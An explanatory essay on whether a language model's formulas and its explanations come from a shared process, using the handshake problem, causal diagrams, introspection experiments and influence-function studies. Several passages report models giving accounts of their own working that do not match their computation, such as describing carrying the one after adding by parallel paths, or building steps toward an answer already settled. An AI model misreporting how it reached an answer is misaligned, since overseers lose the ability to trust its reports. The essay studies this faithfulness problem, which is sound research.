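# Do a language model's formulas and its explanations of them come from the same process?

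## How a language model writes a formula and explains it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked a quantitative question, it often gives a formula, meaning a general expression that solves the problem, and explains why the formula holds. It can produce a correct formula, a correct explanation or both by recalling texts that resemble the question. Readers tend to treat the explanation as the reasoning that led to the formula, as a teacher does with the working on a good student's homework, but the possibility of recall means that this inference needs an argument.

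### The handshake problem

Ten people are in a room, and each shakes hands once with every other. Each person shakes nine hands, but multiplying 10 × 9 counts every handshake twice, once for each person in it, so there are 90/2 = 45 handshakes. For n people, the formula is n(n-1)/2.

The handshake problem is common in textbooks. *Counting Rocks!* (Adams, Emmrich and colleagues, 2021), an undergraduate introduction to combinatorics, opens its first chapter with a version for five students and solves it several ways. One solution counts every handshake twice, 5 × 4 = 20, and halves the result to get 10. Another adds up the new handshakes each student makes, 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. A third draws a dot for each student and a line for each handshake, then counts the lines. The adding method also works for ten people (9 + 8 + ... + 1 = 45) and never counts a handshake twice. So the same formula has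 several sound explanations, and someone who offers one of them may have used another, or none.

Small changes to the problem change the answer. If everyone gives everyone else a present, Anna's present to Ben and Ben's present to Anna count separately, so the total is not halved. The formula is n(n-1), and ten people exchange 90 presents. If ten people come as five couples and shake hands with everyone except their partners, each person shakes eight hands. The total is 10 × 8 / 2 = 40, which is the original 45 minus the five handshakes within couples. For n people who come as couples, the formula is n(n-2)/2.

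The two changes affect different parts of the familiar solution. The remark about double counting is false for presents and the n-1 is wrong for couples, but each is still correct in the other case. A person who understands the original explanation can make either correction in a few seconds.

### Tokens, weights and internal state

A program called a tokenizer first splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's numbers with those of earlier tokens only, then transforms the result. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 36 layers.

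The model uses the numbers at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called next-token prediction, produces both the formula n(n-1)/2 and the sentence that explains it, a few characters at a time. The model has no separate stages for solving and explaining, unless it has learned something that works like them.

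A language model's computation uses two sets of numbers, its weights and its internal state. Developers set the weights through training. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. The weights are fixed by the time a user types a question. The internal state consists of lists of numbers, called activations, which the model computes anew for each text at every position and layer. Researchers with access to a model can record the activations, and can also overwrite some of them partway through the computation to see which outputs change.

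Whatever a model uses from its training to solve the handshake problem is stored in its weights. Researchers often call using this material "retrieval", which can mislead readers because much of the AI industry uses the word for searching documents. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used it in the industry's sense in *FormulaReasoning*. They compiled a database of 272 formulas from Chinese junior high school physics examinations, trained a program to find the relevant ones, and gave those to language models along with the question. In such a system, anyone can look up which formula the search returned.

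Retrieval in the other sense means recall from the weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test in which researchers gave models sentences with a gap, such as one about where Dante was born, and checked how highly the models ranked the right word. Wei and colleagues asked models which continent Kenya is in. The question doesn't contain the word "Africa", so the model has to supply it. They then changed a component of the internal state at the end of the question that reflected which country it was about, while leaving their measure of continent information unchanged. In Qwen, reversing that component changed both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. The timing differed in the other models they studied, Llama and Gemma, but the Qwen result shows that recall is a computation spread over layers, rather than the lookup of a finished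 sentence, and that disturbing it midway can change the result.

It also leaves no record a user could consult. A formula that the model recalled whole looks the same as one it worked out from facts about people and hands.

### Three orders of writing

A model's explanation can depend on all the text before it, including the question, the formula if it comes first, and anything else the model has written. It can also depend on the internal state at those earlier positions, including intermediate results that never became words. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, demonstrates the influence of the internal state with models from the AI company Anthropic. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it. The model's next reply described the word as an accident. When he also inserted a pattern representing bread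 into the internal state before that word, the next reply described the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the difference must have come through the internal state.

Writing a result down still matters because it makes the result available to more layers. If a result first forms in layer 30 at one position, later positions can use it only from layer 31 upward, where few layers remain. Once the model writes the result as a token, that token enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it.

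Text that a language model has not yet written cannot affect text it has already written, but a plan for the later text can. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had planned the closing word, "rabbit", before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed that word in the model's internal state, the line ended in "habit" instead. The order of the text therefore rules out some influences but does not show which of the others occurred.

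Suppose a model opens its reply with n(n-1)/2 and then explains the halving. The written explanation cannot have produced the formula, because it was written afterwards. But the model may have worked through the double count in its internal state while reading the question, in which case the explanation could draw on the same work. The model could equally have composed the explanation afterwards to fit the formula, even if the formula is wrong. For example, a model that has wrongly given n(n-1)/2 for the presents problem can still explain fluently that each present is counted twice.

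In the opposite order, the model writes the derivation first: each of n people shakes n-1 hands, which makes n(n-1), but this total counts every handshake twice, so divide by two. Each token of the formula can then depend on every line above it. AI researchers call reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer a chain of thought, and they have run many experiments that cut or corrupt this text to learn how much the answer depends on it. But if a model can settle on a rhyme a line ahead, it may also settle on a famous formula before it starts deriving it, and then write a derivation that leads to that formula.

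In the third arrangement, the model reasons out of the user's sight before it writes either the formula or the explanation. Most leading models now work this way. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes reasoning that Claude writes before its reply and draws on for the final answer. Developers cannot turn this reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, although the model may skip it for simple requests such as the handshake problem. Users see at most a summary of the reasoning, which a different model writes. OpenAI also withholds the text of its models' reasoning, but the reasoning stays in the context from which the model writes its reply.

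Hidden reasoning gives the formula and the explanation a common source that both can depend on. The original problem remains, though, because hidden reasoning is also text written one token after another, and a formula can appear in its first line with the explanation following. The length of the reasoning also doesn't show which parts led to the answer. *MetaCtrl* (2026) includes a variant of the handshake problem in which six witches shake hands with each of ten sorcerers and nobody else shakes hands. The model reaches the right answer, 60, early on. It then tries other ways of counting, at one point working out the 120 handshakes there would be if all sixteen shook hands with one another. It uses 2,479 tokens of reasoning in all, many of them after it has reached the answer, so a reader who saw only the length could think the derivation was longer than it was.

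A user who reads the answer "45" may then ask, "why did you divide by two?" Whether the model can still use its hidden reasoning to reply depends on the product. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, and its older models lose it. Anthropic keeps it for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and discards it for older ones. When the reasoning is gone, the model recomputes its internal state from a conversation that retains only the original question and the visible reply, so its explanation has about the same basis as one from a stranger who has just read the exchange.

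### Justifications and process reports

Someone who asks a model "why did you divide by two?" may want to know why halving is correct or what led the model to halve.

A justification explains why the formula is correct for the problem, for example that n(n-1) counts every handshake twice and so must be halved. Anyone can check this without knowing anything about the model. A process report describes how the model arrived at the formula, as in "I multiplied the number of people by the number of hands each one shakes, then halved the result." This is a claim about a particular computation, so combinatorics can't confirm it.

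A model can justify an answer correctly and still misdescribe how it got there. A Claude model did this when it added 36 and 59 along two parallel internal paths and then described carrying the one. A model can also describe its working accurately when the working is wrong. If it answers 45 to the presents problem and says it halved 90 to remove repeats, it may have done exactly that, but the halving is a mistake.

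Ordinary mathematical prose can phrase an argument as a report of what somebody did. Adams and colleagues write of the five students that "we counted" 20 handshakes, but counted each one twice. Mathematicians read this as an argument, and the "we" as a courtesy to the reader. A model that learned from thousands of such pages will write "we counted" or "I counted" in the same way, so the first person is weak evidence that the sentence describes anything inside the model.

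There is also reason to doubt process reports that are plainly meant as such. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but may have no relation to the computation behind them. Lindsey points out that even a correct description may not come from self-examination, since a model can describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, just because its developers trained it to. He therefore also requires the description to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. In tests of this kind, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named a concept he had inserted into their internal state in only about 20% of trials, even with the most favorable settings.

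In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the insertion test on large open-source models. The models could detect that something was off but couldn't reliably identify it, and they named common, concrete concepts instead. If reports about handshakes work the same way, a model asked how it got its formula would tend to name the best-known method, whatever it had done. The double count is a likely candidate here, and because it is also an excellent justification for the formula, the answer would sound right.

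Training can make models better at describing their own internal states. Li and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to describe features of the original's internal state, using descriptions from separate analysis tools as the standard. On features not included in the training, the copies scored about 76 out of 100 for agreement with those descriptions. A simple method that reused the description of the most similar known feature scored 58.5, and a model from another family with the same training scored 70.3. Each description covered a single feature, such as one that responds to city names. An account of how a model halved n(n-1) would have to cover many features and the order in which they acted.

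In the handshake problem, it is easy to check the justification for the formula but hard to check a report of how the model produced it, and a correct reply may well contain only the justification. If a model writes both "n(n-1)/2" and "because each is counted twice", did that explanation have anything to do with how it produced the formula?

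## One process, one match or two: the possible causal arrangements

A model could produce "n(n-1)/2, because each handshake is counted twice" in at least five ways, which differ in what the formula and the explanation depend on. In the diagrams below, arrows run from cause to effect.

| Arrangement | Diagram |
|---|---|
| Shared process | prompt → work on the problem's structure → formula and explanation |
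| Joint match | prompt → one recalled passage → formula and explanation |
| Separate matches | prompt → one recalled text → formula; prompt → another recalled text → explanation |
| After-the-fact explanation | prompt → formula → explanation |
| Derivation | prompt → explanation → formula |

The work and the recalled texts are parts of the model's internal state. The prompt can also directly influence the last item in every row, since the model can still read the prompt.

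In a shared process, the model draws a conclusion about the handshakes as it reads the question, for instance that each pair of people shakes hands once. Both the formula and the remark about double counting depend on that conclusion. If the model had concluded that each pair shakes hands twice, the formula would not divide by two and the remark would not appear.

A joint match needs no such result. The online encyclopedia MathWorld gives n(n-1)/2, followed by the argument that adds up each person's new handshakes. A model trained on enough pages like this may learn the formula and the argument as a unit. A question about handshakes would then bring back both, and they would agree because whoever wrote the page made them agree. For the presents problem, the same match would bring back the same formula and argument, and both would be wrong.

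The formula and its explanation don't always appear together in training texts. A student solution on the mathematics education site NRICH gives the formula with both the adding argument and the double count, but the double count also appears in problems about tournament fixtures and the edges of polyhedra. So a model could store the formula as what follows "n people shake hands" and the double count as what follows "why divide by two?", which would make them separate matches. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, raised this possibility for models trained to give answers with reasons, which might learn both tasks well without relying on shared information.

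When the explanation comes after the fact, any process could have produced the formula, even a guess, and the model then writes whatever would justify it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes the explanations models give on request in roughly this way, as further outputs conditioned on a context that includes the original answer. If the model had written n(n-1), it could have explained that each of n people shakes n-1 hands, without mentioning that this counts every handshake twice.

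In a derivation, the formula depends on the lines above it. If someone deleted the line about counting twice, the model would be more likely to write n(n-1). But the order on the page doesn't always match the order in which the model worked. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude settled on the number a calculation should end at and then found steps that led there. Those steps look like a derivation because they are written before the result, but they are an after-the-fact explanation of it.

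### What "separate" means

A shared process and a joint match both give the formula and the explanation a single source, but a joint match involves no reasoning about the problem. Proving that both halves of the handshake answer came from one source would therefore not show whether the model had worked anything out.

A single answer can also mix arrangements. On the couples problem, a model might recall n(n-1)/2 whole, work out how many handshakes to subtract, and then justify the recalled part with a remark from some other text. Two routes can even contribute to the same word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it uses both an intermediate step that represents Texas and a shortcut that skips that step. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, likewise expect most models to mix reasoning with explaining.

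So it is better to define separateness for a particular answer, by what would happen if someone interfered. The formula and the explanation are separate if, with the prompt fixed, changing what produces the formula leaves the explanation as it was, and changing what produces the explanation leaves the formula as it was. Write F for the formula, E for the explanation, and M_F and M_E for whatever in the internal state produces each of them. With "do" for a change that an experimenter makes by hand, the claim is that

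P(E | prompt, do(M_F)) = P(E | prompt) and P(F | prompt, do(M_E)) = P(F | prompt).

The probability of each possible explanation must stay the same, but the wording can vary because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

To apply this definition, an experimenter has to make a change that meets three conditions. First, the change must come after the model reads the problem, because scrambling its reading of the word "handshake" would disturb both the formula and the explanation under every arrangement. Second, it must cover everything between the reading and the formula. Even in a shared process, the last steps, such as laying out the fraction, affect only the formula, so disturbing those alone would make one process look like two. Third, the model must not be able to read the altered formula when it writes the explanation. Researchers can prevent that by keeping the written formula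 the same while they change the internal state, or by asking for the explanation in a separate run.

If changing the source of the formula changes the explanation, but changing the source of the explanation doesn't change the formula, the explanation probably came after the fact. The opposite result suggests that the model derived the formula. If one change to the internal state alters both, and the model could not have read either output while producing the other, they have a common source, which may be a shared process or a joint match.

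### Common causes and screening off

In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events occur together more often than expected by chance, either one causes the other or an earlier event causes both. In after-the-fact explanation and in derivation, either the formula or the explanation causes the other. The other three arrangements have a common cause, which is the model's work on the problem in a shared process, the recalled passage in a joint match, and only the prompt in separate matches.

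The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of two actors in a theatre troupe who tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. If the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others, each is ill on 17% of nights. Both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights if their illnesses were independent, but in this example both are ill on 7.3%.

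Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is. On a night with tainted food, each is ill with probability 0.8, so both are ill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Reichenbach would say that the food "screens off" one illness from the other. In symbols, P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), where C is the common cause, and the same must hold when C is absent.

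For a language model, the prompt is a common cause in every arrangement, so formulas and explanations will be correlated across different problems even if the model recalls them separately. Suppose a model's formulas and explanations are each right 90% of the time for the ordinary handshake problem and 30% of the time for the version with couples, and that they are independent within each problem. In an even mixture of the two problems, each is right 60% of the time. Both are right in 45% of cases, the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.3 × 0.3, compared with 36% if they were independent across the mixture. The extra nine points come entirely from one problem being easier than the other.

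A researcher can't remove this effect by sorting prompts into rough groups; only holding the exact prompt fixed is sure to remove it. According to the encyclopedia entry, a coarse description of a common cause generally fails to screen off its effects from each other. "A question about handshakes" is a coarse description because it covers both problems in the example, and the correlation remains within that group.

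In the theatre troupe example, when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%, so on about one such night in eight they fell ill for other reasons. Likewise, proof that a model usually produces its formulas and explanations by a shared process would not show that it produced a particular reply that way.

### Why repeating the question cannot help

Suppose a researcher fixes the exact prompt to remove the effect of difficulty. She asks for the formula alone in one run and the explanation alone in another, with no reasoning beforehand, and collects a thousand such pairs. Under any of the five arrangements, wrong formulas won't be paired with wrong explanations more often than chance would predict, even if one process produces both.

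With the same weights and the same prompt, the internal state at the end of the prompt is the same in every run, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. What varies is the random draw by which the software picks each token. The formula therefore depends on its prompt, the weights and one series of random draws, and the explanation depends on its prompt, the weights and another series. The two series are independent, so with prompts and weights fixed,

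P(F and E) = P(F) × P(E).

If the model halves in 80% of its formulas and mentions double counting in 80% of its explanations, and each formula is paired with an explanation from a separate run, 64% of the pairs will have both features. This is true whether the model works the problem out or recalls two unrelated texts. A shared process would happen once in each run with the same result, so it couldn't make the formula and the explanation vary together. If the software always picks the most probable token, there is no random variation either, and so no correlation to measure.

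The philosopher Frank Arntzenius makes a related point about physics. If each state of the world fixes the next, every transition has a probability of 0 or 1, so any other probabilities must belong to the starting conditions. Similarly, a researcher has to change the conditions under which the model produces a formula and an explanation to find out whether they depend on the same thing.

A researcher can change the prompt, for example by having people give each other presents instead of shaking hands, and see whether the division by two and the remark about double counting disappear together. Separate matches also make the formula and the explanation correlate across problems, so it is best to change one fact and leave the rest of the wording nearly the same. She can also overwrite part of the model's internal state, or change its training data. If the model relies on a joint match, removing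 the pages that print the formula and its argument together should weaken both. If it relies on separate matches, removing the texts that one match draws on could leave the other intact.

Asking for both in a single run restores a correlation between the formula and the explanation, but even a perfect match is weak evidence that they come from one process. The model can read whichever it writes first while it writes the other. If the formula comes first, the remark about double counting might appear in exactly the 80% of replies whose formula halves the count, even if no shared process produced the two.

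Hidden reasoning changes the argument because the model samples it too, so it differs from run to run even when the prompt is the same. A researcher who can save the hidden reasoning could have the model generate it once and then continue from it twice, once to get the formula and once to get the explanation. Each continuation would be conditioned on the reasoning but not on the other continuation. Suppose the reasoning identifies the double count in 80% of runs and both continuations always follow it. Then 80% of pairs will have both features, compared with 64% if the two were independent given the prompt. They are independent only once the hidden reasoning is held fixed as well.

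A correlation in this experiment would show that the formula and the explanation both depend on the hidden text, but not whether the model worked that text out or recalled it. The experiment works only if both continuations start from the same reasoning. If someone asks for the formula in one new chat and the explanation in another, the model samples separate reasoning for each, and the answers are again independent.

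In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew similar diagrams for instructions, visible reasoning and answers. Fu and colleagues added hidden reasoning to the diagrams.

### What makes two computations one process

All this assumes that we can tell one process from two. Computer scientists have found that hard even for short programs whose every line they can read. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) discuss Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder, which takes fewer steps. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, but a programmer who cares about speed has reason to distinguish them. Blass and colleagues conclude that no definition of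 sameness suits every purpose. A 2025 paper with the same main title replaces the yes-or-no question with a measure of distance between programs.

We want to learn whether the explanation can be evidence about how the model got its formula. That purpose rules out some ways of counting processes.

Counting shared components can't settle whether a formula and its explanation come from the same process, because both pass through the same layers of the same model and so always share some parts. Even specialized parts can serve different calculations. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers and copied its components into a larger one, which they then trained mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the addition components for both addition and subtraction. Yet 7 + 2 and 7 -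 2 are different calculations, and an explanation of one doesn't explain the other.

Two computations can also behave alike while sharing few parts. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied five models on ten tasks. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can still do the task when the researchers disrupt everything else. The circuits for tasks of linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, overlapped little with one another. Yet each circuit did the other tasks of form better than tasks such as reasoning, so their abilities look related.

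Another way to count processes is by shared sensitivity: the formula and the explanation count as coming from one process if the same changes to the problem alter both. This is useful evidence, and often the only kind that people outside an AI company can collect. But the same word can also lead a model to recall two separate texts. If a model has seen many pages about couples at parties, the word "couples" may bring up n(n-2)/2 from one page and a remark about partners from another.

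A shared intermediate result suits the purpose better, and *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a candidate. The paper examines how Llama-3 8B answers simple word problems without writing any steps. At the last position of the prompt, the model forms a representation of the required operation, such as addition, around layers 13 and 14. The numbers reach that position at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins at about layer 18.

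Cheng and colleagues then took the internal state from a problem with letters in place of numbers, whose answer was x - y, and patched it into a problem whose answer was 5 + 3 = 8. The patched model favored 2, which is 5 - 3. This worked even when the two problems were worded differently, so the patched state carried the operation rather than a memory of a particular text. In the problem with letters, the middle layers also represented the subtraction before it was needed, since the first token of the answer was just "x".

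An explanation could draw on the same state. If the patch also changed "she bought three more" into "she gave three away" in an explanation the model wrote separately, the formula and the explanation would both depend on the same intermediate result about the problem. Cheng and colleagues measured only the answers, so their experiment establishes that the state affects the answer but doesn't test whether it also affects the explanation.

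The criterion leaves some hard cases. Blass and colleagues ask whether two programs are the same algorithm if they do the same calculation but format the output differently, and whether the answer changes if the formatting takes considerable work. A formula and a paragraph of explanation are very different formats. A model could work out that each pair shakes hands once, turn that into a correct formula, and then garble the paragraph. In that case, the process seems best described as shared up to the intermediate result and separate after it, so an error in the paragraph needn't cast doubt on the formula.

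The dependence can also be asymmetric. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for three-operand problems also handled two-operand problems, while the circuit for two-operand problems handled only those. Similarly, an explanation may use everything the formula uses and additional information, such as the reason order doesn't matter.

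A model might also reach the formula by adding 9 + 8 + ... + 1 and explain it by the double count. There is still no agreed answer to when two proofs are essentially the same, a question David Hilbert considered including in his 1900 address on open problems, but we may not need one here. If both arguments start from a result that the model worked out, that each pair shakes hands once, the explanation is good evidence that the model had the structure of the problem right, even though it is a false description of how the model did the counting.

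### When recall counts as reasoning

Everyone who solves the handshake problem uses something they already know. A student who remembers "multiply, then divide by the number of times you counted each thing" is using memory, but most teachers would still say that she reasoned, provided she checked how many times she had counted each handshake. She can't get the answer from the rule alone, because she also has to recognize that a handshake involves two people. If the problem were about presents, the relevant fact would be different, and so would the answer.

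The same distinction applies to a language model. If it recalls a general procedure and fills it in with facts from the question, it is working on the problem's structure, and an explanation that depends on those facts comes from the same process as the formula. If it recalls n(n-1)/2 because the question resembles a familiar one, it has made a match, even though the formula is correct and general.

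A long series of small steps lies between these. Blass and colleagues describe a program that answers a question by making six yes-or-no checks in a row, where each result determines which check comes next. There are 63 possible checks. At the other extreme, a program can make all 63 at once and look up the answer in a table. The programs in between make the first few checks by table and the rest one by one. Each program differs from its neighbor by a single check, which hardly seems enough to make it a different algorithm, but the programs at the two ends look very different.

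A language model could fall anywhere in a similar series. It might store the finished answer to the handshake problem, separate answers for handshakes, presents and couples, a formula for counting pairs with some cues for when to halve, or only the general rule. A model with enough stored answers would pass any test that used only those variations. To distinguish it from a model that stores only the rule, a researcher would need a variation whose answer the first model had not stored, such as guests who arrive in threes and shake hands with everyone outside their own group. Each of n guests then shakes n-3 hands, so the total is n(n-3)/2.

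## How training could store a formula apart from its justification

Training determines whether a model stores finished answers or a general rule, and whether it stores a formula together with the reason for it. The usual training objective does not require the model to store the two together.

### What the objective rewards

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. For one document, the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens:

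loss = -log p(token 1) - log p(token 2 | token 1) - log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) - ...

Suppose one web page continues "the number of handshakes is" with n(n-1)/2, and another continues "we divide by two because" with a remark about double counting. The loss falls when the model makes either continuation more probable. It depends only on those probabilities, not on how the model computed them. A model that works out both continuations from one conclusion about pairs of people therefore has the same loss as a model that uses two unrelated cues but assigns the same probabilities.

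Many documents give a formula without a reason. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) includes two examples from the training data of commercial models. One is a JavaScript function that computes the slope of a line as (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1). The other is a multiple-choice question with four expressions for the slope, followed by the letter of the correct one. Neither explains why this fraction measures steepness. Other documents give a reason without a formula. For example, a teacher might explain to a pupil why a league of ten teams doesn't need 90 matches. Textbooks often give both the formula and the reason.

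Training could form the two cues behind separate matches through repeated pairings. Each time "shakes hands" comes shortly before n(n-1)/2, training strengthens the connection between the internal features those words activate and the tokens of the formula. It does the same for "why divide by two" and the remark about double counting. Once the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, its loss on that token is only about 0.01. Even a perfect derivation could lower the loss by no more than that, so there is little pressure to replace the cue with reasoning.

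Cues of this kind could also lead a model to apply a familiar technique to a problem that the technique no longer fits. They would explain why the Claude model added by two parallel paths but described carrying the one, since it could have learned to add from examples of sums and learned to explain addition from school textbooks.

The order of the formula and the explanation within a document also matters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, tested the effect of order with invented facts, such as that a substance called gleem is composed of hydrogenium and oxium. They wrote training passages about gleem and estimated how much each would help a model complete a sentence stating what gleem is made of. Passages that named gleem before its components consistently scored high, and passages in the opposite order scored lower.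 Deleting the word "gleem" from the reversed passages made almost no difference to their scores, so their small remaining influence did not come from the link between gleem and its components. If formulas work the same way, a page that gives n(n-1)/2 and then the reason may help a model explain the formula without helping it derive the formula from the reason.

### What favors a shared computation

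A model has a limited number of weights, and the same formula applies to questions about handshakes, league fixtures and lines between dots. Storing one rule for counting pairs takes less room than storing a separate answer for each setting, and the rule also lets the model predict the formula in new settings.

Worked solutions also favor a shared representation for the formula and its explanation, because each helps to predict the other. A division by two is much more likely after "this counts every handshake twice", and a remark about double counting is much more likely after a division by two. A model that represents the fact that order doesn't matter can use it for both predictions.

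*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) provides some evidence that worked solutions can give a model a usable procedure. In training a model with about a billion weights, researchers replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic grade-school mathematics problems. The model then solved problems more complex than any of those, including one that takes 11 steps, so it can't have stored their whole solutions. But the worked solutions consist of steps that lead to a number, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that learns a formula also learns why it is correct.

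A model can also benefit from explanations in its training data without using them as arguments. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) reports experiments in which small models learned from answers accompanied by explanations averaging 36.3 tokens. When the researchers kept only the 15 tokens that most affected the answer, the models did about as well. A list of keywords provides little justification, so at least some of the benefit came from associations between words.

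### Training on checked answers

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers often train models on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose the program rewards the answer "45" and the model writes its explanation afterwards. The reward is the same whether the explanation is sound or nonsense, so on average this training doesn't push the explanation in any particular direction.

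If the model writes its working before its answer, working that helps it reach 45 earns more reward, so training can make the answer depend more on the working. But if the model already recalls the formula for a problem, working that contributes nothing earns the same reward as a real derivation. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that when models are trained only on their final answers, the only constraint on their reasoning tokens is that they help produce the answer.

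Developers can also reward the explanation by having people or another model grade it. A grader who reads only the text can tell whether double counting justifies the halving, but not whether the model halved for that reason. These rewards should therefore improve the model's justifications more reliably than its reports of how it produced the formula.

### Estimating the influence of a document

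The most direct way to find out whether a model learned something from a document is to remove the document, train the model again and compare. Nobody can afford to do this for each of the millions of documents behind a large model. An influence function estimates the result from the weights of the model that already exists:

influence = (gradient of the output) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the document)

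The gradient of the document lists, for each weight, how much a small increase in that weight would raise the document's log-probability. The gradient of the output does the same for the model's answer. H, called the Hessian, describes how quickly the loss on all the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse reduces a document's effect in directions where moving the weights would quickly raise that loss.

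Suppose a model has a single weight, the gradient is 3 for the document and 2 for the output, and H is 12. The influence is 2 × 3 / 12 = 0.5. Training on the document raised the log-probability of the output by about 0.5, which made the output about 1.65 times as probable. A negative influence would mean that the document made the output less probable. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

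### Which documents influence mathematical answers

Ruis and colleagues used this method on two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of the line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 - 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Each model was at least 80% accurate on each of its reasoning tasks.

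| Result | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7.4% | None |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared in the sample but ranked low. For example, a document containing 5 + 4 = 9 ranked 2,140th for a question that needed that sum.

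Documents also tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same type. For the 7B model, the average correlation between the influence scores for two slope questions was 0.32, compared with 0.06 for two factual questions. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining knowledge of procedures from many documents that contain similar reasoning, which is unlike retrieval.

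Slope questions share wording as well as a method, so the researchers wrote control questions that kept the wording but required no reasoning. One states that a line has a slope of -22 and then asks for its slope. For the 7B model, the scores for this control had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the scores for the real slope questions.

The comparison with controls gave weaker evidence for linear equations. Of the 190 possible pairs among the twenty questions, only 34 had a higher correlation than every pairing of a linear equation question with a control. Ruis and colleagues attribute the correlations for this task mainly to superficial features. Layout also affected the slope results. Two replies from the 35B model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while two from the 7B model with the same answer but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55.

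The sample is only part of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the influential documents they found were relevant. They also left out the later fine-tuning data. Their estimates cover the parts of each layer that transform a token's numbers, but not the attention parts that combine those numbers with the numbers of earlier tokens. A model that works out a formula from several facts in a question has to combine those facts, so leaving out attention could matter here.

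The researchers also computed influence over the whole completion, which is a bigger problem for comparing the formula with its explanation. In a typical slope answer, the model first writes that the slope is the change in y divided by the change in x, then substitutes the numbers. A document could score highly because it made the formula, the layout of the steps, or the subtraction more probable.

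The replies also use the slope formula without explaining why it is right. Suppose a model recalled that formula whole because the question contained the word "slope", and then did the arithmetic. The same documents would influence its answers to every slope question, many of them would contain the formula, and few would contain the final number. Ruis and colleagues found this pattern. Their study is good evidence that the models didn't look up finished numbers, but it leaves open whether they recalled the formula.

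### Ranking documents for the formula and the explanation separately

A researcher could get closer to the question by ranking the documents twice, once by their influence on the tokens of the formula and once by their influence on the tokens of the explanation. The mathematics makes this easy. The log-probability of a completion is a sum over its tokens, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

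influence on the completion = influence on the formula + influence on the explanation.

Suppose one document scores 0.9 for the formula and 0.1 for the explanation, and another scores 0.5 for each. Both score 1.0 for the whole completion, so ranking documents by that total would not distinguish them.

If the formula and explanation for the handshake problem come from separate matches, they should produce two rather different rankings of training documents. Code, tables and answer keys might rank highest for n(n-1)/2, while discussions of double counting might rank highest for the explanation. If both come from a shared process or a joint match, more of the same documents should rank highly for both.

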